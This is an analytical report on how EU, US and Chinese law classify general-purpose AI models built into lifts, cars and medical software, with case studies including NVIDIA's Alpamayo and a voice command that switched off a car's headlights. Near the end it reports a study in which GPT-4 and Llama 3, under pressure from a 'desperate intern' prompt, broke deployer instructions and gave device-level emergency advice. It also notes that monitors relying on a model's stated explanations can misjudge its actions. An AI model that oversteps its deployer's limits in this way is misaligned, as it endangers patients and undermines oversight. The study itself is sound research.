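| Door control in a lift | Efficient operation | Close the doors on someone | Yes, because of its failure |
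| Targeting for a crop sprayer | Using less chemical | Spray people nearby | Yes, because of its failure |
| Combustion optimiser in a gas appliance | Saving energy | Cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion, if the design allows it | Yes, if the design allows it |
| Heating scheduler | Saving energy | Leave rooms cold or raise bills | No |
| Lane assistance in a car | A better driving experience | Steer the car into a collision | Yes, because of its failure |
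| Music recommendations in a toy | Entertainment | Play the wrong song | No |

The gas-appliance optimiser and the heating scheduler are both meant to save energy, and neither has a safety function. The optimiser adjusts how the gas burns, so a bad setting may produce carbon monoxide. The scheduler learns when the household is at home and decides when to heat, so a mistake leaves people cold or paying too much. The same general-purpose model could do both jobs, but it would be part of a safety component only in the optimiser.

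The condition about the optimiser's design could matter if the appliance also has a conventional sensor that shuts off the gas when combustion becomes dangerous, whatever the AI does. The manufacturer could then argue that a failure of the optimiser no longer endangers anyone. The draft does not discuss this case, but its focus on how the product is built supports the argument, provided that the shut-off is independent of the optimiser and no single fault can disable both. If the argument holds, the Act gives integrators a reason to add an independent guard, which is good for safety. An AI guard would not have the same advantage, because stopping the appliance in a dangerous situation is a safety function, so the guard would itself be a safety component.

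### Comfort, convenience and efficiency

Under Article 6(1a), which lawmakers added in July 2026, an AI system is not a safety component if people use it solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The European Parliament and Council explain that the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. They add that an AI system does not have a safety function merely because it is inside a regulated product.

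Article 6(1a) excludes some convenience functions from the definition of a safety component. A company that sells a voice assistant for cars or a "smart" controller for boilers will naturally describe its product as a convenience. But under Article 6(1b), a system is still a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. A system that controls lift doors therefore remains a safety component even if every document about it mentions only shorter waiting times.

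The word "solely" narrows the exclusion too. A model that both answers questions about a machine's manual and warns workers about overheating does not qualify. An integrator could split the two functions into separate systems, but the one that gives the warnings would still be a safety component.

The new paragraphs leave some room for argument when a product endangers property but not people. Article 3(14) covers danger to people or property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. The maker of an efficiency controller that can burst a pipe in an empty building could argue that Article 6(1a) removes the controller from the class and that Article 6(1b) does not bring it back. A function that can burst pipes probably does not count as "non-safety related", but no court has decided this.

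A smaller difference is that the law refers to failures that "would" endanger people, while the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, a web version of the draft guidance, refers to failures that "could". A car that suddenly steers towards oncoming traffic has endangered its passengers even if the driver reacts in time. A manufacturer that relied on the word "would" to argue that most lane-assistance errors endanger no one, because the driver corrects the wheel, would be confusing danger with harm.

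A label such as "comfort" or "efficiency" does not by itself keep a function out of the high-risk class if the function can injure someone. But providers classify their own systems first, and national authorities may review the result only later. A provider that has not examined how its product fails may honestly believe that the product is only a convenience.

### Products that need an outside check

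An AI system used as a safety component is high-risk only if product law also requires a third-party conformity assessment. EU product laws draw on a common set of assessment procedures, called modules A to H. In module A, the manufacturer checks its own product, normally without outside help. Most of the others involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. Lawmakers choose the module according to the product's complexity and risk, and reserve self-assessment alone for simple, low-risk products.

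If the law lets every manufacturer of a product assess it without a third party, the second condition is not met and the AI in the product is not high-risk. The rationale is that the product's own rules have already classed it as low-risk, but those rules may have been written before anyone thought of putting a language model in it.

When a smart thermostat that learns a household's routine fails, it usually causes nothing worse than discomfort. Under the draft, it can still be a safety component if its failure causes more than that, and a footnote mentions children and vulnerable users. A thermostat might, for instance, switch off a frail person's heating during a cold week. But the Radio Equipment Directive lets manufacturers assess the safety of such a device themselves, so if no other law in Annex I covers the thermostat, it may be a safety component and still not be high-risk.

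Some radio products need an outside check only because they might interfere with other signals. Under Article 6(1c), an assessment required solely for risks of this kind has not counted towards the second condition since July 2026. This is sensible, as radio interference usually has little to do with whether the AI is safe. But it also means that a dangerous function in a connected device cannot become high-risk just because the device's antenna needs approval. The manufacturer must still make the device safe under the directive, but does not have to meet the AI Act's specific requirements on matters such as data and human oversight.

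Manufacturers of some other products may assess them themselves only under certain conditions. For some toys, for example, the manufacturer must have followed harmonised standards, which are official European technical standards, for all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the toy. A manufacturer might reason that it is not "required" to undergo an outside assessment, since it can lawfully avoid one, and that its AI is therefore not high-risk.

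The European Commission disagrees, arguing that the manufacturer's choice of procedure cannot determine whether the product is high-risk and that the mandatory use of standards is itself a form of stricter scrutiny. The literal wording of Article 6 gives the manufacturer a reasonable counterargument, but the preamble of the EU's toy regulation and the Digital Omnibus both support the Commission. Article 43(3), as amended by the Omnibus, provides that a product's high-risk classification does not take away the option to rely on harmonised standards. This provision would have little purpose if a product with that option could never be high-risk.

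A manufacturer can use self-assessment for a high-risk system only if it applies standards, or official specifications in their place, that cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements as well as those of the product law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, which European Parliament Research describes as covering quality management, a separate duty from the technical requirements. The rules do not apply until 2028, but if they applied today, manufacturers relying on standards alone could not use self-assessment for a high-risk system.

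### Section A and Section B

A system can meet every condition so far and still face almost none of the Act's high-risk requirements if its product falls under a law in Section B of Annex I. Section B lists laws with their own approval systems, such as those for vehicles, aircraft and railways. Section A lists laws that follow the EU's common model for product rules, such as those for toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices. Machinery moved from Section A to Section B in July 2026.

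For Section A products, the integrator must meet the Act's requirements directly, and the assessment under product law includes them. If the gas appliance with the dangerous optimiser needs an outside check, its manufacturer will have to show that the AI system has proper risk management, suitable training data, adequate accuracy and human oversight. Some of these requirements may become lighter, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection, so that manufacturers do not have to meet similar requirements twice. The system stays high-risk in those cases.

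Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from nearly all of the Act. The only parts that still apply are the classification rule, a new provision on testing, and the final provisions, several of which amend the laws for particular sectors. The technical requirements do not apply, nor do suppliers' duties under Article 25 to help the integrator. A model provider still has its duties for the model itself, because they do not depend on the product.

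Lane assistance is a safety component under the failure limb, but vehicles are in Section B. Its manufacturer therefore does not have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, even if lane assistance also meets the second condition and counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, an online checklist of six questions, could mislead a carmaker because it has no question about which section the product is in.

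The European Parliament and Council write that the sectoral laws covering Section B products will incorporate requirements corresponding to the AI Act's "in due course". The Act amended several of these laws so that the Commission must take its requirements into account when adopting detailed rules, and the Omnibus extended this duty to more parts of aviation law. Taking the requirements into account leaves the Commission more freedom than adopting them. The Omnibus sets no deadline except for machinery, where new rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

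A new provision, Article 60a, may bring the requirements into practice earlier. It lets member states allow companies to test Section B products in real conditions against the AI Act's technical requirements. A state must first adopt a framework with safeguards. Uuk reports that the Commission briefed member states on such frameworks for autonomous vehicles on 18 November 2026. These tests could produce useful evidence about models in cars, but they are voluntary for both states and manufacturers.

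For products in Section B, safety-critical uses of general-purpose models may well be classed as high-risk, so the claim that they escape the class is only half right. At least for now, though, they escape most of the requirements that the Act places on high-risk systems, and how much protection remains depends on the law of each sector.

### When the rules start, and products already on sale

No product has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that standards were missing and that national authorities were being set up slowly. Until the new dates, a lift or medical device with a model inside is subject to the same ordinary product safety law as one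 without.

The grace period in Article 111(2) has a longer effect than a delay with a known end date. It exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules start to apply, for as long as their design does not change significantly. The exemption covers a type and model rather than individual units, so a company only needs to have lawfully sold one unit before the rules apply. For example, a medical-device company that sells the first copy of its treatment tool in June 2028 can still sell identical copies in 2035 without meeting the AI Act's requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

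The Commission's May draft still gave 2 August 2026 as the cut-off. The text lawmakers adopted ties the cut-off to the date the high-risk rules begin to apply, which gives makers of regulated products two more years to bring new types under the exemption. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before August 2028, even if a product would benefit from a few more months of testing.

A significant change to the design ends this exemption, and the provider must then comply in full. Design changes are fairly easy to identify in most machines, but products based on general-purpose models change more often and less visibly. An update that first lets a voice assistant control a machine's speed should count as a significant change. Replacing the model with a new generation probably should too, since earlier test results may no longer hold. It is less clear whether the exemption ends when a model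 provider adjusts a hosted model and the integrator changes nothing, because neither the Act nor the Omnibus defines how large a change must be to count as significant.

How long products stay exempt will depend largely on how authorities treat such updates. If every new version ended the exemption, few products that use a hosted model could keep it for long. Integrators that have the model file could keep the exemption by staying on an old version, even after the model's provider had released one with fewer faults. If updates rarely counted, a product could remain exempt even after it came to behave quite differently from the one first sold.

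## Vehicles: from voice assistant to steering and braking

Vehicles are in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so vehicle law largely determines what a carmaker has to prove about a model in its cars. Proving it is much harder if the model plans the car's path than if it only answers the driver's questions. Carmakers and their suppliers do not always make clear which of these a model does, or whether it began as a general-purpose model.

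### Which cars contain a general-purpose model

The best-documented example is Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models. These vision-language-action models take in camera images and text, and produce a planned movement and a written explanation. One of them, Alpamayo 1.5, is built on another NVIDIA model, Cosmos-Reason2, according to its documentation, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026). Cosmos-Reason2 is in turn a further-trained version of Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-8B*. A carmaker that distils Alpamayo 1.5 into a smaller model for its cars therefore relies on both NVIDIA and Alibaba, though it may never have dealt with Alibaba.

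The documents along this chain do not fully agree. The Cosmos-Reason2 page includes self-driving cars among the model's uses but lists its "life critical impact" as "None Known", while NVIDIA recommends Alpamayo 1.5 particularly for rare, safety-critical situations. The Cosmos-Reason2 page also warns that the model may misread scenes with fast camera movement or with low light and motion blur, which are common when driving at night.

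It can even be unclear which base model a developer used. NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) names Cosmos-Reason as the base of the first Alpamayo model. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), Jeon, Lee and colleagues examined the published code and found that the released model uses Qwen3-VL, whereas the first Cosmos-Reason came from the older Qwen2.5-VL. The downloadable model may therefore differ from the one described in NVIDIA's paper.

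It is also unclear whether any car on sale contains Alpamayo. In January 2026, Electrek reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had confirmed the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first production car with Alpamayo's reasoning abilities. But NVIDIA's announcement about the CLA does not mention Alpamayo, and in August NVIDIA still expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027. According to the announcement, an AI system does the main driving in the CLA while the driver supervises.

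The supplier also varies by market. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* names NVIDIA as the partner for Western markets and Momenta, a Chinese driving-software company, as the partner for China. Two cars with the same feature name may therefore contain unrelated models.

Volvo plans to use NVIDIA's newest software for motorway and city driving, according to Anderson's *Future Volvos Will Have Door To Door Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia* (2026). The Chinese news outlet 界面 identifies the software as Alpamayo in *英伟达推出自动驾驶安全评估框架* (2026). In October, Potter noted in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of NVIDIA's European projects was yet a full commercial service. NVIDIA has also begun to offer a model that runs in the car itself, alongside its cloud-based teacher models. This model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, is meant to fit a vehicle's limited computing power,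 according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026).

Many driving models are not built on a general-purpose model. Their developers train them from scratch on recorded driving, so they can in principle know everything that went into them. The industry's terms make this difference hard to see. "End-to-end" means only that one trained system handles every step from camera images to a path, and a "foundation model" for driving may have been trained only on driving.

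A model built on a general-purpose one starts with broad knowledge of the visual world. In NVIDIA's tests, Qwen2.5-VL scored 62.2 per cent on questions about road scenes without preparation for the test, and Cosmos-Reason scored 66.2 per cent. Most of this ability seems to have come from Qwen2.5-VL's original training, which neither NVIDIA nor a carmaker controlled.

For several well-known systems, the origin of the underlying model is unclear from public descriptions. The British company Wayve supplies driving software to carmakers. GamesBeat's *Four major car makers adopt Nvidia Drive Hyperion for high-automation self-driving cars* describes a Nissan programme as "powered by Wayve software", and Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Stellantis has demonstrated Wayve's system in two prototypes. The Chinese carmakers Xpeng and Li Auto market vision-language-action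 models as their own. Each would then be both model provider and integrator, unless it started from someone else's model.

| System | General-purpose base? | Supplier of the driving model | What the model does | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes, Qwen3-VL by way of Cosmos-Reason2 | NVIDIA | Plans motion and explains it | Development tool; distilled versions expected in cars around the end of 2026 |
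| Mercedes-Benz CLA | Unconfirmed | NVIDIA in Western markets, Momenta in China | Plans motion under the driver's supervision | Production |
| Future Volvo cars | Likely, if they use an Alpamayo model | NVIDIA | Plans motion | Announced |
| Nissan and Stellantis projects | Unconfirmed | Wayve | Plans motion | Development |
| Xpeng and Li Auto | Unconfirmed | The carmakers themselves | Plans motion | Production |

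### A planner, a controller and an emergency brake

A carmaker can let a model plan the car's path without making it solely responsible for braking. In a layered design, a slow planner proposes a path, a fast controller follows it, and a conventional emergency-braking system can override both. Alpamayo 1 is a useful example of such a planner because its code is public.

Jeon and colleagues traced how it works step by step. The model receives the last four images from each of four cameras, taken a tenth of a second apart, and the car's positions over the past 1.6 seconds. Its language component writes a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is crossing. Another component then plans the car's movement, starting with 64 random pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, and improving them in ten rounds.

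Each pair consists of an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ*, a measure of how sharply the path bends. Conventional software turns the pairs into a path with these formulas:

vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + aᵢΔt

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + κᵢvᵢΔt + ½κᵢaᵢ(Δt)²

Here *v* is the car's speed, *θ* its direction and *Δt* a tenth of a second. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, and the model's planned braking would slow it by 5 metres per second every second. After one step, the car's speed is 27.3 metres per second. The software multiplies the average of the old and new speeds by 0.1 seconds to get the distance travelled, about 2.75 metres. It then does the same for the other 63 steps.

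NVIDIA chose this method partly because models that predict positions directly are sensitive to noise in the sensor data. The method also produces paths that a car can physically follow, though these paths can still lead to a collision.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the component that plans the car's movement draws on the language component's internal calculations at every layer, not just on the finished written explanation. The explanation and the movement can therefore disagree. In NVIDIA's tests, they matched in 62 per cent of cases after the initial training. This fell to 53 per cent when NVIDIA rewarded the model only for better explanations, and rose to 85 per cent when it added a reward for consistency. Even then, a safety monitor that relied on the explanation could have been wrong about the planned movement in up to 15 per cent of cases.

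The controller compares the car's actual position and speed with the planned path many times a second and adjusts the steering, motor and brakes. In its simulations, NVIDIA used a model predictive controller, which repeatedly calculates the commands that will keep the car closest to the path over the next few moments. If the next plan is late, the controller keeps following the old one, so the car may drive smoothly on an outdated plan.

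The emergency-braking system has a much simpler task. It divides the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the car is approaching it, and brakes if the resulting time is below a set limit, whatever the planner and controller command. For a car travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead, that time is 1.4 seconds. Even if the car braked hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it would still hit the vehicle, but at about 41 km/h.

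This layer needs its own connection to the brakes and preferably its own sensors. If it shares a camera with the planner and the sun blinds the camera, both may miss the same obstacle. The layer protects against only some of the planner's mistakes. For example, it will not stop the car from turning the wrong way into an empty one-way street. It can also cause a crash by braking suddenly for a shadow on a motorway.

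NVIDIA's system for the CLA is more elaborate and runs a conventional safety system alongside the AI. According to *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, by the software company Spyrosoft, both systems propose paths, an "arbiter" picks the safer and more comfortable one, and a mathematically defined safety limit applies to either. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts Huang described. Spyrosoft considers the conventional system the part engineers can certify, because they can trace it to the requirements of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles.

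The difficulty with this design is that the arbiter may have to accept the AI's path in unusual situations, unless the car can simply slow down and stop. NVIDIA wants the AI for situations that nobody can cover with rules, and the conventional system is least able to offer a good alternative in those same situations.

### How delay limits the model's role

At 100 km/h, a car covers 2.8 metres in 0.1 seconds and 27.8 metres in one second. The measured delays of Alpamayo's first version range from a small part of this to far more:

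| Test | Delay | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, path without an explanation | 0.029 s | 0.8 m |
| NVIDIA, explanation and path | 0.099 s | 2.8 m |
| NVIDIA, explanation and path, both written token by token | 0.312 s | 8.7 m |
| Jeon and colleagues, explanation and one path | about 4 s | 111 m |
| Jeon and colleagues, six alternative paths | 13.3 s | 370 m |
| Jeon and colleagues, six paths after optimisation | 4.1 s | 114 m |

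The two teams' delays for producing a single path with an explanation differ by a factor of about 40. NVIDIA used a powerful workstation processor and five rounds of refinement, while Jeon and colleagues used a compact desktop computer and the standard ten. The model size and the number of images may also have differed. An integrator therefore has to measure the delay on the computer that will be in the car rather than rely on the figure in the model provider's paper.

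NVIDIA's model took 99 milliseconds, 70 of which it spent writing the explanation. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the drivable area in 11 per cent of cases with the explanation and 17 per cent without it. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent with the explanation, but this difference was smaller than the uncertainty. NVIDIA also tested the model on city streets, where the car drove without human intervention.

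A longer delay before braking can greatly increase the speed of a crash. With hard braking, a car needs about 48 metres to stop from 100 km/h. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, the car stops after 51 metres. If it takes one second, the car is still travelling at 72 km/h at that point.

Judging a system requires knowing its worst-case delay as well as its usual one. If a child steps into the road just after the cameras have taken their images, the child will not appear in the next plan, only in the one after it. For a planner that finishes one plan before starting another, this can double the delay from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

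The length of the explanation can vary too. The computer in Jeon and colleagues' tests generated about ten tokens a second. The explanations had between 11 and 20 tokens, but the software allowed up to 256, which would have taken about 25 seconds. In that time, a car at 100 km/h would travel about 700 metres. A lower maximum would prevent this, although the researchers warn that it might harm the model's reasoning.

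A model that takes 4 seconds to respond can still give useful advice that is not urgent, such as to change lanes well before roadworks, while a faster model does the driving. Jeon and colleagues say that developers often combine models in this way. A model that reliably responds in 0.1 seconds can plan the path itself. Neither model is suitable as the last protection against a collision, because emergency braking needs a response time that is very short and guaranteed.

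General-purpose models not adapted for driving are much further from meeting these requirements. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* (Walford, 2026) describes how three researchers let leading language models drive a Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park. GPT-6 drove better than Grok and Claude, but the car moved forward in short lurches.

### A voice command that switched off the headlights

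A model can cause danger without planning the car's path. On the night of 25 February 2026, a driver in China asked the voice assistant of a Lynk & Co Z20 to turn off the reading light. The car turned off its headlights and soon afterwards hit a roadside barrier. The Drive's *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* reports that there is dashcam video of the crash and an acknowledgement from the company. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that nobody was injured.

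Mu Jun, a senior manager at Lynk & Co, confirmed the fault and apologised the next day, according to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026). The company had already sent out a software update that allowed drivers to turn off a moving car's headlights only by hand.

It is unclear whether a general-purpose model made the mistake. Internet Info Agency writes that the system misinterpreted the command as one to turn off all exterior lights. Global Times (2026) instead describes a problem with the "linkage" of the lighting system, which could mean that the assistant understood the request correctly and ordinary software then switched off too many lights. Determining which happened would require the car's records of the command and of the software's response.

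Lynk & Co's remedy was sensible in either case. The company took away the assistant's ability to turn off the headlights while the car is moving, instead of relying on it to understand commands better. This simple, independent guard would also help with a problem that Internet Info Agency reports in another car, the Zeekr 001, where the command "Turn off all lights" could turn off the headlights too. There the assistant would have done what the driver literally asked, so better language understanding might not have prevented the problem.

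InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* reports that owners tested other brands and found some that might have the same weakness. The tests were informal, so they do not show how common the problem is. But a carmaker could easily overlook it, because the lights and the voice assistant may each work as intended until somebody connects them.

### What the authorities learn about the model

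Before a manufacturer can sell a type of vehicle in the EU, a national authority has to approve it, largely on the basis of UN regulations. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the responsible UN forum adopted new rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026. These include Regulation No. 185, which according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026) applies to cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles.

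According to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the new rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and monitoring after sale. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the draft's general standard is that the system must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". UN News (2026) reports that auditors must check the safety management system, and that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible.

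This approach suits driving models because no fixed set of tests could cover everything they might do on the road. But what the authority knows then depends heavily on what the manufacturer includes in the safety case. None of these main requirements specifically obliges the manufacturer to name a general-purpose base model. An assessor can ask which model the system came from, but a manufacturer that bought a distilled model may not know.

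UN Regulation No. 156 covers vehicle software updates. It requires manufacturers to have an approved process for managing updates and to check whether each one affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. A new driving model would clearly require this, but a carmaker might more easily overlook an effect on the approval when it gives its voice assistant access to one more switch.

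In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. No federal authority approves a car before sale, so manufacturers don't have to tell one at that stage which AI model the car uses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects afterwards and order recalls. Software updates don't need prior approval either, but if an update repairs a safety defect, the manufacturer has to report it as a recall.

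NHTSA learns about some failures through an order, first issued in 2021, that requires companies to report certain crashes in which driver assistance or automated driving was on shortly before impact. Walford's October round-up of *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026) describes a possible case, in which a Tesla reportedly using Full Self-Driving assistance killed a pedestrian on a California motorway. The reporting form has a field for the software version, which may help investigators find the model later but does not identify the base model it was built on. Companies would not have to report a crash like the one in the Z20 under this order if only the voice assistant was involved.

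The June rules could change the American system, but they would not take effect there automatically. Alongside Regulation No. 185, the UN forum prepared a global technical regulation that countries without UN type approval can use. Its requirements, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), include a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and reporting after sale. Each country would have to implement the regulation through its own regulatory process, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

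In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. Since 2021 it has also required manufacturers to file over-the-air updates and to get approval before using them to add or change automated driving functions. These controls depend on what the vehicle can do, and apparently not on where a model comes from. A ministry official said in July 2026 that 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars in China that year had driver assistance that both steers and controls speed, and 34.2 per cent had assistance that follows a navigation route (网易科技, *渗透率冲到70%！*, 2026).

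| | Check before sale | Must the manufacturer name the general-purpose base? | After a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A national authority approves the vehicle type | No specific duty in the main requirements, but assessors can ask | The manufacturer returns to the authority if the update affects the approval |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle itself | No, as there is no approver | No prior approval; repairs of safety defects count as recalls |
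| China | The ministry approves the vehicle type | No specific duty apparent | The manufacturer files the update; changes to automated driving need approval |

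## Medicine: from note-taking to diagnosis and treatment

Every car on sale must meet vehicle safety law, whatever software it contains. Medical software is often not covered by a comparable law, because a program counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A company can use a general-purpose model to write up consultations without involving a regulator, but it needs a regulator's permission for a product that uses the same model to recommend drug doses.

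### How a stated use makes software a device

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes. Most devices in class I, the lowest, can go on sale without a review. Class II devices usually need a "510(k)" clearance, for which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Class III devices generally need full approval. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that using a language model does not in itself make a product subject to these rules.

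Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether a product counts as a medical device also depends on its intended purpose. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a program is a medical device if it checks prescriptions against a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses, even though it never acts on the patient's body. American law exempts much software of this kind.

### The American exemption for advice a doctor can review

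Since 2016, American law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
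- It gives recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA relaxed its policy on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Critics had complained that its 2022 guidance imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). That guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. FDA still reads the law this way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. Such software legally remains a device, so FDA could resume enforcement without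 a new law.

For example, FDA will now tolerate software that recommends a particular antibiotic to a doctor based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It will also tolerate software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble. If the prediction covers only the next 24 hours, FDA regulates the software, presumably because the doctor may have to act before checking it. FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for a revision of this size.

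The exemption depends heavily on the doctor's review. FDA acknowledges that people rely too much on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure, so it excludes urgent decisions. For other decisions, the maker must enable doctors to review a recommendation, but generally does not have to show that they review it effectively. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, most physicians who thought a citation supported the model's wrong answer gave up their own correct one. A tool that displays its sources, as FDA recommends, can therefore still mislead a doctor who reads them.

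A general-purpose model also makes it harder for an integrator to give doctors the information they need. FDA recommends describing the data behind the software so that doctors can judge whether it represents their own patients. In one of its examples, FDA considers a tool trained on 100,000 mammography cases from ten clinics to be a device, partly because doctors cannot find out details such as the breast density and ethnicity of the patients in the data. An integrator that builds on another company's language model usually knows much less than that about the model's training. Since FDA accepts other approaches, the integrator could argue that its recommendations rest on named clinical guidelines instead, but it would then have to make sure that the model applies the guideline it cites.

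### Why most diagnostic software is high-risk in the EU

The Medical Device Regulation has no such exemption. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Other software is in class I unless it monitors the body.

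Makers can normally assess class I software themselves, but from class IIa upwards they need a notified body. The AI Act classes AI software as high-risk if it needs this outside assessment and is either a medical device itself or a safety component of one. That covers most AI software sold to suggest diagnoses, including products built on general-purpose models, but their makers do not have to meet the high-risk requirements until August 2028.

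In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, as part of a separate reform of the device rules. If the European Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, most of the Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to diagnostic software, as is already the case for software in cars. The proposal would also let more software into the lower device classes.

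### A scribe that starts to suggest diagnoses

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. American and European regulators generally don't treat simple note-taking as a medical device function. But summarising a conversation involves leaving things out, and omitting an allergy from the notes can be as dangerous as a wrong diagnosis.

The integrator may be able to add a panel that lists possible diagnoses by changing only the existing model's instructions. In the United States, the scribe can still remain outside the medical device rules if it bases the list on symptoms and test results and shows the doctor the reasons for it. In the EU, the same update makes the scribe a medical device in class IIa or higher and a high-risk AI system.

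Another update could make the scribe a device in the United States too. A scribe already records sound, and the FDA lists software that diagnoses bronchitis from a patient's cough as a device because it analyses a signal. A scribe that warned the doctor about possible sepsis would also be a device, because sepsis requires a quick response.

| What the product does | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
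| Writes up what doctor and patient said | Generally not a device | Generally not a device |
| Lists possible diagnoses for a doctor, with reasons | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Gives a doctor the only plausible diagnosis | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if the other criteria are met | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Warns a doctor of possible sepsis | Device | Device, probably class IIb or III |
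| Finds abnormalities in an X-ray | Device | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Recommends treatment to a patient | Device, though FDA may not enforce the rules for some low-risk products | Device, class IIa or higher |

A product's use can also change without an update. If the scribe has a chat box, a doctor can ask it what is wrong with the patient. The maker may not advertise this use but may not block it either, so the product works as a diagnostic tool even though it is documented as a note-taker. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by focusing on areas such as administrative work.

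### General chatbots in clinical use

General-purpose chatbots can lead to the same result without an integrator. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the public increasingly uses them for clinical decisions, even though their providers say people should not. A doctor who asks such a chatbot about a patient is using a product that no regulator has assessed for that purpose. ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*.

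*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether instructions can keep a general-purpose model within the American exemption. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 a prompt based on FDA's guidance. The prompt allowed the models to support a health professional's judgement but prohibited specific diagnoses or treatment instructions, especially in emergencies. The researchers then asked for advice about preventive care, followed by advice about an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or a stroke. Finally, they added a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran each of five medical scenarios five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each kind of request.

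Neither model's final answers broke the rules on preventive care, although Llama 3 broke them in four responses before replacing the text with a refusal. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52 per cent of Llama 3's gave advice specific enough to make the software a medical device. After the intern's plea, the shares were 80 per cent for GPT-4 and 36 per cent for Llama 3.

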